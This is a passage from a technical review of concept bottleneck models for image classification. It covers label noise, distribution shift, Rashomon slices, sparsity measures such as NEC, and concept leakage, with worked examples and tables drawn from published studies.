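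The model trained on pictures where every object shares the concept shows the opposite mismatch. Its concept accuracy is only 0.70, but the fixed classifier reaches 0.99. A misplaced cutoff would explain this. If every score is too high by the same amount, many yes-or-no answers are wrong, but the correct colour still scores highest.

The fixed classifier can also be too harsh. If only the "red" scores were too high, the rule would classify most objects as red, even if red objects scored higher on "red" than all the others. Subtracting a constant from the "red" scores would fix this. A poor result therefore shows that the scores can't be used as they are, but they may still capture the right concept on a shifted scale. A concept AUC would distinguish shifted scores from scores that don't capture the concept, because it depends only on how they rank the objects.

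Two other measures would not have revealed the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared each learned concept direction with a reference direction. The cosine similarity was 0.02 both for the model with randomly flipped labels, which passed the fixed-classifier test, and for the Grounding DINO model, which failed it. When image vectors fill only part of their space, very different directions can produce nearly the same scores. A leakage measure was 0.56 for the correct concept layer and 0.41 for the one trained on abstract patterns, so the faulty layer appeared to leak less.

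### Random and systematic label errors

In the random-flip experiment, the scores still worked even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that random errors average out in training, but systematic errors don't. For example, if a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the concept layer learns to treat water as part of the concept "boat".

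Write c̃ for the surrogate label, c* for the true label and vⱼ for entry j of the image vector. The concept layer is linear and learns by squared error or the usual cross-entropy. Once it has fully fitted the surrogate labels, the average of (score − c̃) × vⱼ is zero for every j, because otherwise a small change to weight j would reduce the loss. At the same weights, the slope of the loss on the true labels is the average of (score − c*) × vⱼ. Subtracting the first average, which is zero, leaves

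slope of the true loss = E[(c̃ − c*) × vⱼ],

where E stands for the average over images. If this is zero for every j, the learned weights are also the best ones for the true labels. That happens when the surrogate labels are correct, or when their errors have no systematic relation to the image features.

Suppose four of ten photographs show water, and vⱼ is 1 for those four and 0 for the rest. Only one of the four has a boat. A model that labels all four "boat" makes three errors of +1, so the average is 3/10 = 0.3, and a smaller weight on water would make the concept layer more accurate. If the model had instead missed the real boat and labeled only one of the other water photographs "boat", the errors would be −1 and +1, and the average would be zero.

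Random flips don't quite satisfy the condition, though. With 25% of labels flipped, a concept that is present gets an average label of 0.75 and an absent one gets 0.25. The errors therefore tend to be negative where the concept is present and positive where it is absent, so they do vary with any feature that indicates the concept. (Schmalwasser and colleagues report no such correlation for random flips. That would be expected if they correlated the size of the errors and ignored the sign.) For a layer trained with squared error on plenty of data, the learned score becomes

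0.25 + 0.5 × (the score it would have learned from correct labels).

This squeezes the scores together but preserves their order and the cutoff at 0.5. It changes every concept's scores in the same way, so the fixed rule still picks the same class.

With less data, random label errors can do a lot of damage. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels in CUB and trained supervised models with the altered labels.

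| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

Averaging out errors takes many examples, and many CUB attributes are rare. After 40% of the labels are flipped, most attributes are marked as present in about 2,000 training photographs, however rare they were before, so the false positives for a rare attribute far outnumber the true ones. Most of the damage was to about 23% of the concepts, whose accuracy fell to 39.6% at the highest noise level while the others stayed at 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction all came from that 23%. Elements has far fewer concepts, and researchers can generate as many pictures for it as they need.

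### Why Grounding DINO did worst

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how strongly each source's errors correlate with the image features. The average correlation on Elements was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They note that Grounding DINO would be the preferred source of labels by this criterion alone. But the ranking is reversed under the fixed classifier, where the values are 0.04 for Grounding DINO, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.78 for DINOv3.

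The correlations are too close together to support much of a ranking, and they ignore the size of the errors. If every error were half as large, the correlation would stay the same, but the slope in the formula would be halved. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that scores become unfaithful only when the errors are both large and correlated with the features, so covariance, which includes the size of the errors, would match their theory more closely than correlation does.

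Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, while Elements consists of simple shapes on a white background, so the model's last place there is probably weak evidence of how it performs on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the first 50 CUB attributes and found that errors from all three sources correlated significantly with image features. Systematic errors therefore occur on real photographs too, but the correlations don't measure how much harm those errors do.

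### Correct labels on the wrong pictures

A concept layer can also fail when all its labels are correct. Post-hoc models often learn their concepts from a separate dataset such as Broden, where a striped pattern may look quite different from a striped object in the task. This is a covariate shift, because the images change while the concept's meaning stays the same. A layer trained on abstract patterns was 98% accurate on similar patterns but only 77% on the task.

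Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which limits how large the error on the task can be:

task error ≤ error on the concept data + d/2 + Ω + λ.

Here d measures how different the two sets of pictures are, Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the best single concept layer for both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both sets. This is a strong assumption because a shared meaning guarantees that one correct rule exists, but a linear layer may not be able to express it.

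To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets of image vectors apart. If its error rate is e, then d is about 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5, which gives d = 0. With e = 0.05, d is 1.8, and the bound on the task error is at least 0.9. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, a bound this high guarantees almost nothing, so the estimate is more useful for comparing concept datasets than for certifying one.

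The estimate tracked the actual loss of concept accuracy well, with a correlation above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB and Broden. It needs no concept labels for the task, so someone with several concept datasets could use it to choose between them.

On a melanoma task, Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the negative examples, those without the concept, could also substantially change the meaning of a concept direction. A direction named "striped" may also encode a second concept, such as "red".

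### The Rashomon set

Two accurate models can use different concepts without either being wrong. One might identify a bird mainly by its wing pattern and the other by its beak, when both parts are visible in the photograph. The statistician Leo Breiman called this general situation the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's film, which shows one crime from four conflicting perspectives.

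The Rashomon set contains every model f of a given kind whose loss L is close to that of a good reference model:

L(f) ≤ L(reference) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats a large set as an opportunity, because a designer can choose the model with other desirable properties at almost no cost in accuracy. But the set can also include models that are right for bad reasons. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) notes that accurate image models often rely on "shortcut" features that people can't see or would treat as secondary.

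The loss determines whether models with wrong concepts belong to the set. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues add the share of misclassified images to the share of wrong concept labels and set ε to 0.03. Suppose the reference model misclassifies 10% of images and gets 5% of concept labels wrong, for a loss of 0.15. A model that misclassifies as many images but gets 30% of concept labels wrong has a loss of 0.40, above the limit of 0.15 + ε = 0.18.

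The limit is less strict when most concepts are absent. The CLIP model in the matched pair of Panousis and Marcos had a concept precision of 0.18, but its loss by this formula is about 0.365, compared with 0.323 for the supervised model. With the supervised model as the reference, the cutoff is 0.353, which the CLIP model would miss by only about 0.01.

### Training ten different models together

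No one can list every neural network in a Rashomon set, and many of them would differ only trivially. Feng and colleagues therefore look for a small group of accurate models that differ as much as possible, which they call a Rashomon slice. Their ten models share one frozen image network. Each adds its own small trainable modules inside that network and has its own concept layer and final classifier. Leaving out a constant, training minimises

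largest class loss + largest concept loss + α × average similarity.

The "largest" losses are those of whichever model is currently worst, so no model can end up much worse than the others. The similarity is the cosine between two models' concept vectors for the same image, and α sets how strongly training penalizes this similarity.

All ten models learn from the same concept labels, but they can all be accurate and still have different concept scores. A score can be any positive or negative number, and a positive score means "present". For example, one model might score "red wing" and "white belly" at (3, −1) and another at (1, −3). Both pairs of scores mean that the bird has a red wing and no white belly, but the cosine similarity between them is only 6/10 = 0.6. Training can thus reduce similarity by changing the sizes of the scores, without changing any answer.

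This might lead the models to encode extra information in the size of their scores. Feng and colleagues tested for that on AwA2. Leakage about the class averaged 0.157 in the slice and 0.184 in comparable models trained without the similarity term, which shows no sign of an increase.

They compared the slice with three other ways of producing ten models: training each from a different random seed, switching off random parts of one model (dropout), and giving a shared concept layer ten classifiers. For each model, they listed the ten concepts that most influenced its predictions, then counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists. The count includes only models in the Rashomon set, and a dash means none qualified.

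| Dataset | Source of the concepts | Slice | Random seeds | Shared concept layer | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | Human labels | 59 | 43 | 33 | 19 |
| CUB | Human labels | 63 | 51 | – | – |
| CelebA | Human labels | 6 | 6 | – | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Language model and CLIP | 61 | 36 | 19 | 14 |
| HAM10000 | GPT-4 and CLIP | 57 | 36 | – | – |

(HAM10000 is a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions. On CelebA, the models had only six concepts to choose from.)

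On AwA2 and CIFAR-10, the slice classified about as well as the alternatives or better, though its concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower. It used 2.8 GiB of memory on AwA2, while ten separately trained models used 37.1 GiB, but it needed 176 passes through the data instead of 34. A larger α made the models more varied but tended to reduce concept accuracy, most clearly on CUB.

Feng and colleagues also looked at the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, two blue birds that models often confuse. With random seeds, the models recognised 88.7% of the buntings but only 72.7% of the grosbeaks. With the slice, they recognised 92.0% and 81.3%. The average similarity between the models' concept vectors also fell, from 0.80 to 0.61. CUB has only about 30 test photographs per species, so the improvement for the grosbeak amounts to two or three photographs per model. The slice also trains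 small modules in a frozen network, while the other models retrain the whole network, and this difference could account for some of the gain.

### When different reasons are harmless

The models in the slice relied on different features to recognise a beaver. One used its chewing teeth and small size, and another used mostly the absence of features such as stripes. All the concept predictions that Feng and colleagues show for these examples match the labels.

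That still doesn't establish that the models detected those features. Because AwA2 labels whole species, a model can match the label for "chewing teeth" even when the beaver's mouth is hidden. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues more generally that an accurate concept prediction may rest on the wrong internal evidence. The wing and beak models would be equally good explanations only if each based its score on the part it names. The evidence is weaker still on CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, because the concepts come from an automatic process and a model can match the labels by repeating that process's mistakes.

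Feng and colleagues mark some of the evidence as spurious, including "jungle" in one of the beaver models, but their published key seems to have two categories reversed. It defines spurious evidence as an absent concept with a negative weight, yet these two negatives multiply to a positive contribution. A lack of stripes can therefore correctly support "beaver", and the lack of a jungle could be a good reason too.

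### What happens when someone uses the models

Differences that accuracy hides can appear when a person corrects a concept. In the two-species example, the trained classifier scores the correct species as 4 − 4 × (red wing). If a birder notices the red wing and changes its value from 0 to 1, that species' score falls from 4 to 0, so a true correction causes a mistake. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a similar effect on a synthetic robot task. Correcting the concepts made most models more accurate when they used the true concepts, but could make them less accurate when they used automatically generated ones.

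Noisy training labels also limit how much concept corrections can help. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept, a CUB model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but one trained with 40% of its labels flipped reached only 53.1%.

Models within a slice also vary in their response. Feng and colleagues took eight concepts related to tigers and reversed the scores of five at a time. The same change had no effect on some models' accuracy on tigers but reduced others' by as much as 99.5%. Because the reversals replaced correct values with wrong ones, the experiment measures how much each model depends on those concepts, not how well it would accept a correction.

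New kinds of data can also reveal differences between models that were equally accurate before. A model whose "red wing" score depends on the reeds behind a marsh bird will probably fail when someone photographs the bird over snow. *Measuring What Matters* tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, on robots with types of feet that it had not seen in training. A probe trained on the new robots predicted their foot shape from these vectors with 99% accuracy, but one trained only on the familiar robots was between 30% and 90% accurate, so the vectors contained the information in a form that a probe trained before the change could not reliably use.

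*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that equally accurate models can disagree on individual cases, and this disagreement can serve as a warning. Feng and colleagues let the ten models vote and accept a class once its share of the vote reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system asks an expert about a concept and gives each model a new weight proportional to exp(−concept loss), where the loss covers only the concepts the expert has answered. If no class reaches the threshold after a fixed number of questions, the system makes no prediction.

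Suppose seven models vote for the bunting and three for the grosbeak, and the threshold is 0.8. The expert answers a question about one concept. Each of the seven models has a loss of 0.1 on that concept and gets a weight of 0.90, while each of the three has a loss of 1.5 and gets a weight of 0.22. The bunting's share rises from 0.70 to about 0.90, so the system accepts it.

In tests on beavers and on one type of skin lesion, this method made predictions for more images than a safeguard built on a single model or on random seeds. It also required fewer questions, and its predictions were more accurate. The skin dataset has no human concept labels, so the "expert" answers there presumably came from automatic labels.

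Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all share. Ten models trained on labels that mark a boat wherever there is water may all detect a boat in a photograph of an empty lake. An expert's answer would expose the error, but the system only consults an expert when the models disagree about the class.

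## Does using fewer concepts restore their meaning?

Limiting a model to a few concepts makes its explanations easier to read and makes it harder for the model to rebuild the image vector, but it doesn't make the concepts correct. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still recognised birds almost as well as an ordinary network, and it needed only one or two of the phrases per prediction.

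### How many concepts can a person read?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show an explanation of why a scene classifier predicted "bedroom" that lists 37 concepts, from "bed" at +4.2 and "coffee table" at −1.5 down to "flower" at −0.1. To find out how much of such an explanation people can use, they gave explanations of different lengths to 125 participants recruited online. On average, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when given eight concepts, and 56.8% when given 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts in an explanation.

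Even short explanations helped only a little. Participants who saw eight concepts predicted the classifier's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images as the explanation. This difference is small relative to the standard deviations, which were 24 and 30 percentage points.

The study predates most open-vocabulary models, which often have far larger vocabularies. The label-free ImageNet model has thousands of concepts, but its sparse classifier uses only a few dozen for each class.

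### Sparse weights and sparse activations

In that label-free model, most of the final classifier's weights are zero. The class "crow" might have nonzero weights only for "black wing" and "hooked bill". Every explanation of a crow prediction then uses those two concepts, even when the photograph shows only the bird's head.

A model can instead have sparse activations, meaning that most concepts are switched off for any one image. The masks of Panousis and Marcos work this way. The model could use "hooked bill" for a close-up of a crow and "black wing" for a photograph of one in flight, so a class can have more concepts than any single explanation includes.

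Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model with sparse activations for both whole images and parts of images. It cuts an image into 16 patches, uses CLIP to compare each patch with a list of attributes, and learns an on-off switch for each attribute in each patch. Another set of switches selects class names for the whole image, and an attribute can be active only if it belongs to one of the selected names.

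They compared the active attributes with human labels using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard = (attributes marked by both) / (attributes marked by the model, the people or both).

If the model marks four attributes and people mark five, with three in common, the index is 3/6 = 0.5. A model that marks nothing scores zero.

On CUB, the switches agreed with the human labels for 81.0% of the attributes, but the Jaccard index was only 17.6%. The switches were wrong on about 59 attributes per photograph, nearly twice as many as if they had all been off.

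The index rose to 32.5% when they used the typical attributes of the species instead of those in the individual photograph. Selecting class names first encourages the model to infer attributes from the species, and if it often does so, we would expect this rise. The two sets of labels may also mark different numbers of attributes, which would affect the index.

Using fewer concepts does little by itself to restore their meaning. In the Clarity study, keeping CLIP's 16 highest-scoring concepts instead of 32 hardly raised precision.

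### Counting the concepts behind a class

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) to measure how sparse the classifier weights are. It is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in W) / (number of classes).

Here is a small classifier with three species and four concepts:

| Species | Red wing | White belly | Hooked bill | Long tail | Nonzero weights |
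|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Oriole | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Auklet | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are six nonzero weights and three species, so the NEC is 2. The vocabulary still has four concepts, and the oriole uses more than the average.

To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the classifier with a strong penalty on its weights and then relax the penalty until the number of nonzero weights is close to the target. They then remove the smallest remaining weights to match the target exactly. They recommend an NEC of 5, so that a user can inspect every concept behind a decision.

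Showing only the top five concepts of a model that uses many more is not a good substitute for using fewer concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but that model already had an NEC of 5, so there were hardly any weights to remove.

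NEC can be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which are one class in ImageNet whether they are peeled or growing in a field. The class may need many concepts even though each photograph needs only a few.

A concept's contribution to a decision is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that together supply 95% of the total contribution. If the contributions are 4.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 5.0 and the target is 4.75. The first two supply 4.7 and the first three supply 4.9, so the NCC is three. The published value is the average over all images and classes.

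### What happens to random concepts under a limit

The theorem about random concepts gives a reason to expect that limiting the number of concepts would help, because the theorem guarantees almost nothing with only five concepts for an image vector of 512 entries.

But the theorem concerns the total number of concepts in the model, while NEC measures only the number used for each class. A classifier with 512 random concepts and an NEC of 5 can use a different five for each class. There are about 288 billion possible sets of five, and training picks one that works well for each class. The theorem doesn't cover this selection, so only experiments can show how much limiting NEC helps.

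Srivastava and colleagues tested this by comparing random concept layers with trained ones. The table shows class accuracy at an NEC of 5, followed by the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

| Dataset and image network | Random concepts | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% / 77.5% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% / 47.2% | 56.5% / 62.2% | 65.7% / 66.5% |
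| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% / 39.6% | 52.9% / 62.2% | 59.7% / 62.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% / 40.1% | 31.4% / 52.7% | 60.4% / 66.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% / 62.0% | 60.3% / 67.9% | 73.2% / 74.0% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% / 73.4% | 53.5% / 69.1% | 75.8% / 75.8% |

Random concepts lose accuracy at a low NEC in every row, and the drop is large with CLIP. Comparing models at the same NEC is therefore fairer than comparing their accuracy alone. On CUB with CLIP, for example, the label-free model is six points ahead of random concepts when both have an NEC of 5. Comparing the label-free model's 31.4% with five concepts per class to the random concepts' 40.1% average over the six limits would instead favor the random concepts.

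The last row is evidence against the idea that a low NEC controls leakage. Random concepts still reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, 15 points better than the label-free model. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to separate bird species, so photographs of one species have similar image vectors. Among 512 random directions, some will happen to separate a given species from most others, and the classifier can choose those. CLIP was not trained specifically to separate these 200 species, so random concepts work less well with its image vectors.

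Models with equal NEC don't always have equal freedom to choose concepts either. Yan and colleagues' 2023 method gives every class a weight on every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for all 200 species. Its accuracy on CUB with CLIP was 3.6%, compared with 25.4% for random concepts. The random model could use a different five for each species, so this result is weak evidence about which concepts are more meaningful.

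### How "bird pizza" can identify a species

VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB with ResNet-18 is 75.8%, both at an NEC of 5 and averaged across NEC values. Srivastava and colleagues take its strong results at low NEC as evidence of good concepts. De Santis and colleagues found another explanation in how the model gets its training labels.

The object detector checks each image only for the phrases listed for its class, and all other phrases count as absent, so the labels depend on the class as well as the image.

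Suppose a dataset has two species, crows and orioles, with ten training photographs each. The concept list for crows contains only "bird pizza", and the list for orioles contains only "bird ladder". Both phrases are nonsense, but because they contain the word "bird", the detector draws a high-confidence box around the bird in eight of every ten photographs it checks.

| Photographs | Labelled "bird pizza" | Labelled "bird ladder" |
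|---|---|---|
| 10 crows | 8 | 0, never checked |
| 10 orioles | 0, never checked | 8 |

Only crows can get the label "bird pizza". The concept layer learns to give the phrase a probability of about 0.8 for crows and 0 for orioles, which makes that unit a crow detector, and the other unit becomes an oriole detector. The final classifier then needs one weight per species, so the NEC is 1 and almost every prediction is correct.

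If the detector now searches for both phrases in every photograph, it finds each phrase in about eight photographs of crows and eight of orioles. If its errors are unrelated to the species, both units learn a score of about 0.8 for every bird, and the classifier can do no better than chance.

Sensible phrases can become species detectors too. If "black wing" is on only five species' lists, a "yes" limits the answer to those five.

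The shortcut is also easy to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from one image network and found that CUB's attributes were much harder to predict than its species. A unit can therefore learn labels that follow the species more easily than it can learn to detect a black wing.

### The experiment with random phrases

De Santis and colleagues drew random words of three to eight letters from a dictionary and put "bird" in front of each. They made the new vocabulary the same size as VLG-CBM's original and assigned its phrases to species in the same way. They then ran the original code for labelling and training.

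The ordinary network classified 76.7% of CUB's test images correctly. VLG-CBM came close with an NCC of about 1.5, whether its concepts were real or random. Allowing more concepts made little difference to accuracy. The random phrases worked about as well as real ones even at the lowest counts, where sparsity should make leakage hardest.

This weakens the case for using NEC to judge concepts. Limiting a classifier to five concepts can make it harder to identify a species by combining many vague scores, but the limit can't help when a single score already identifies the species.

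De Santis and colleagues then changed only the labelling, so that the detector searched every image for every phrase. Accuracy fell with both real and random phrases, and now depended on how many concepts the model could use. With real concepts, VLG-CBM reached 69.1% at an NCC of 5 and averaged 72.3% over limits from 5 to 30. At low limits, real concepts gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones.

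The random phrases still worked far better than guessing, possibly because the detector's mistakes are somewhat related to the species. It might detect "bird pizza" more often in round birds than in slender ones, and hundreds of such phrases together could help a lot in identifying the species. De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of contributing concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

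Complete labelling also takes a lot of computation. They estimate that Grounding DINO would need about 300 GPU-days to search all of ImageNet's training images for every concept. Their own method instead finds directions in the image network, then uses GPT-4.1 to name them and to label up to about 1,000 images per concept, drawn from across the classes. On CUB, it reached 73.7% at an NCC of 5. At counts of 3 to 5, it beat a version of itself that used random phrases, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards.

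When the labels don't depend on the class, a strict limit on the number of concepts can help distinguish useful concepts from nonsense, but it doesn't establish that the useful concepts are correct. In a separate test on CUB's attributes, GPT-4.1's answers matched the human labels 69.5% of the time when it was given 25 images in a grid, and 74.0% when it was given one image at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from CUB's noisy labels, but a model trained on GPT-4.1's answers can also learn its mistakes.

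### Smaller vocabularies

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the whole vocabulary by merging concepts that respond to nearly the same images. Across 11 datasets, its model, PS-CBM, used 545 concepts on average and classified 78.3% of images correctly. The discover-then-name model of Rao and colleagues used 8,192 concepts and reached 77.3%.

However, PS-CBM has the same labelling problem as VLG-CBM. It labels an image positive for a concept only if their CLIP similarity is high enough and the concept is on the list for the image's class. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy rose sharply when they let each class keep one concept that no other class had. Under this labelling rule, such a concept can be positive for only one class, so its unit could learn to detect the class instead. A test with random phrases would show how much of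 the accuracy depends on this.

They judge models by concept-efficient accuracy, which is

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β,

where m is the number of concepts, k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up, and β is 0.25. For 200 bird species, k is 8. A model with 512 concepts and 70% accuracy has log₈ 512 = 3, and 3^0.25 is about 1.32, so its CEA is 0.70/1.32 = 0.53. With only eight concepts, the divisor would be 1 and the CEA would equal the accuracy.

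Pushing for the fewest possible concepts could make them less meaningful. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 combinations, enough to distinguish 200 bird species, but only if each species has a different pattern of answers. Few sets of real bird features divide the species so efficiently, but meaningless units could, because each species can be given an arbitrary code.

Zhao and colleagues show explanations of the same bird photograph from several models. The PS-CBM explanation lists "dark webbed feet", "dark brown plumage", "long narrow wings" and "black beak". VLG-CBM relies almost entirely on "red or orange beak", which contributes 11.40 to the class score, while the next concept contributes 0.05. Both explanations are short and easy to read, but one describes the beak as black and the other as red or orange, so they can hardly both be right.

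*AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses even fewer concepts. It starts with a sparse autoencoder that has 8,192 directions and a small neural network, called the teacher, that classifies images without concepts. It then repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far and finds the images with the largest errors.
2. In those images, it looks for regions that matter to the teacher but not to the concept model, and lists the concepts that are active there.
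3. It adds the concept from this list that best accounts for the remaining errors.

The process usually stops when the concept model is about as accurate as the teacher or new concepts no longer help. These are the results for the six image datasets:

| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 points |
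| Mixed-20 | 76 | −0.3 points |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 points |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 points |
| ISIC-7, skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 points |

The final classifier is also trained to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so it can stop early once its confidence is high enough. In the examples shown, it reaches 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla after two concepts, and 95% on a photograph of a polar bear after 14.

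*AnyBottle* measures concept quality by how closely the images that most strongly activate a concept resemble one another. Averaged over the six datasets, this consistency score was 0.362 with the full selection method and 0.272 with random selection, which also needed more concepts. But a unit that always responds to reeds would be consistent even if its name were "red wing". The experiments do not compare the concepts with human labels, so they do not test whether the names are correct.

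An automated system names each concept by testing it on edited images, and the paper leaves checking those names to future work. According to the paper, the method also copies the teacher's shortcuts, because it selects concepts by how well they match the teacher's behaviour. One concept for skin lesions is named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin". Hair isn't part of a lesion, so a dermatologist might suspect a shortcut. She is much more likely to notice this name in a list of 447 concepts than in one of 8,192, but she would still have to look at the images to check that it is right.

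## Is extra information in the concept scores always a fault?

Extra information is a fault when it makes a concept's score measure something else. But if a concept list is too short to tell the classes apart, a model needs information beyond the listed concepts to be accurate. CUB's list seems to be too short, since classifiers given the human labels for each photograph identify only about 37% of the birds, while common concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some researchers want to remove the extra information, and others want to keep it where it can't distort the concept scores.

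### How a graded score can reveal the class

The exact value of a concept score can carry leakage, which is class information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a concept layer gives "black wing" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.80 for grackles. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but the final classifier can still separate the species with a cutoff at 0.9.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset in which the concept is useless for predicting the class. It has four groups of points on a plane. The concept is present in the two upper groups and absent in the two lower ones, and each class has one group above and one below. A concept layer can learn the concept perfectly by scoring each point on its height. If it then squeezes the height into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, the centres of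 the four groups get these scores:

| Height | Class | Yes-or-no answer | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | no | 0.12 |
| −1 | B | no | 0.27 |
| 1 | A | yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | B | yes | 0.88 |

A "yes" leaves the two classes equally likely, and so does a "no". The graded score identifies the group and therefore the class. Lockhart and colleagues used a classifier that looks up the three most similar training points. It was right 85.6% of the time with graded scores and 49.5% with yes-or-no answers. (A linear classifier has only one cutoff on a single score, so it could get at most three of the four groups right.)

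Rounding every score to yes or no discards the model's uncertainty, which can help predict the class. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, the points of one class all lie where the concept is hard to determine, so uncertainty about the concept helps identify that class. Rounded answers gave 51.9% accuracy there. They then ran the concept layer many times with random units switched off, rounded each answer and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the first dataset stayed at 49.7%.

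### From the first demonstrations to a measure

Early evidence came from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which reported that concept scores carry information beyond their concepts and that the natural remedies don't fully work. Lockhart and colleagues describe one of its tests, in which a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the correct answer to both concepts was always "no" and couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. The model still reached about 69% accuracy.

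In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with one concept each instead of ten. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the radiologists' true value for the same concept. Its typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, which learn concepts and classes together, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Using all ten concepts only lowered the joint model's error to 0.42, so one score already carried nearly all the information the model used. The sequential models, whose concept layer never learns from the class, had errors much closer to those of the predictor trained on the true values.

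Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) reported in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the final classifier on predicted concept probabilities improves class accuracy but corrupts the concept predictions and makes corrections less effective. They named an insufficient set of concepts as one of two causes of leakage.

Later work tried to put a number on the effect. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores ĉ give about the class y once the true concepts c are known:

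I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. In the four-group example, knowing the true concept leaves two equally likely classes, which is one bit of uncertainty. Adding the graded score leaves almost none, so the leakage is about one bit. Makonnen and colleagues estimate each entropy with a classifier. One classifier predicts the class from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average −log(probability given to the correct class) estimates the corresponding entropy.

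They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates generally fell as this information was reduced, most reliably when the classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees. Some estimates were negative because of estimation error, since the true amount of information cannot be below zero.

By this definition, the useful uncertainty that Lockhart and colleagues wanted to preserve is also leakage, because it predicts the class and is not contained in the true yes-or-no concept.

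Other definitions apply to one score at a time. A concept has task leakage if its score contains more information about the class than its true label does, and inter-concept leakage if its score contains more information about another concept than its true label does. Suppose the "red wing" score also encodes whether the belly is white, and "white belly" is on the concept list. Both definitions can count this as leakage, but the formula above gives zero because someone who knows all the true concepts learns nothing new from the score.

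It also gives zero for every model on CUB if c stands for the cleaned labels. Each species has its own combination of the 112 attributes, so H(y | c) is already zero and nothing can reduce it. The LEAK measure of Debole and colleagues came out low on CUB for a similar reason. Finding the surplus on CUB requires the labels of individual photographs.

### What CUB's own labels support

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Poeta, Pastor and Shaker compared the cleaned species-level labels for the usual 112 attributes with what the crowdworker had marked for each photograph. The two matched on about 82% of the image-attribute pairs, and on about 84% of the pairs that workers had marked with the highest certainty. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked an attribute as present and the majority vote within the species had removed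 it.

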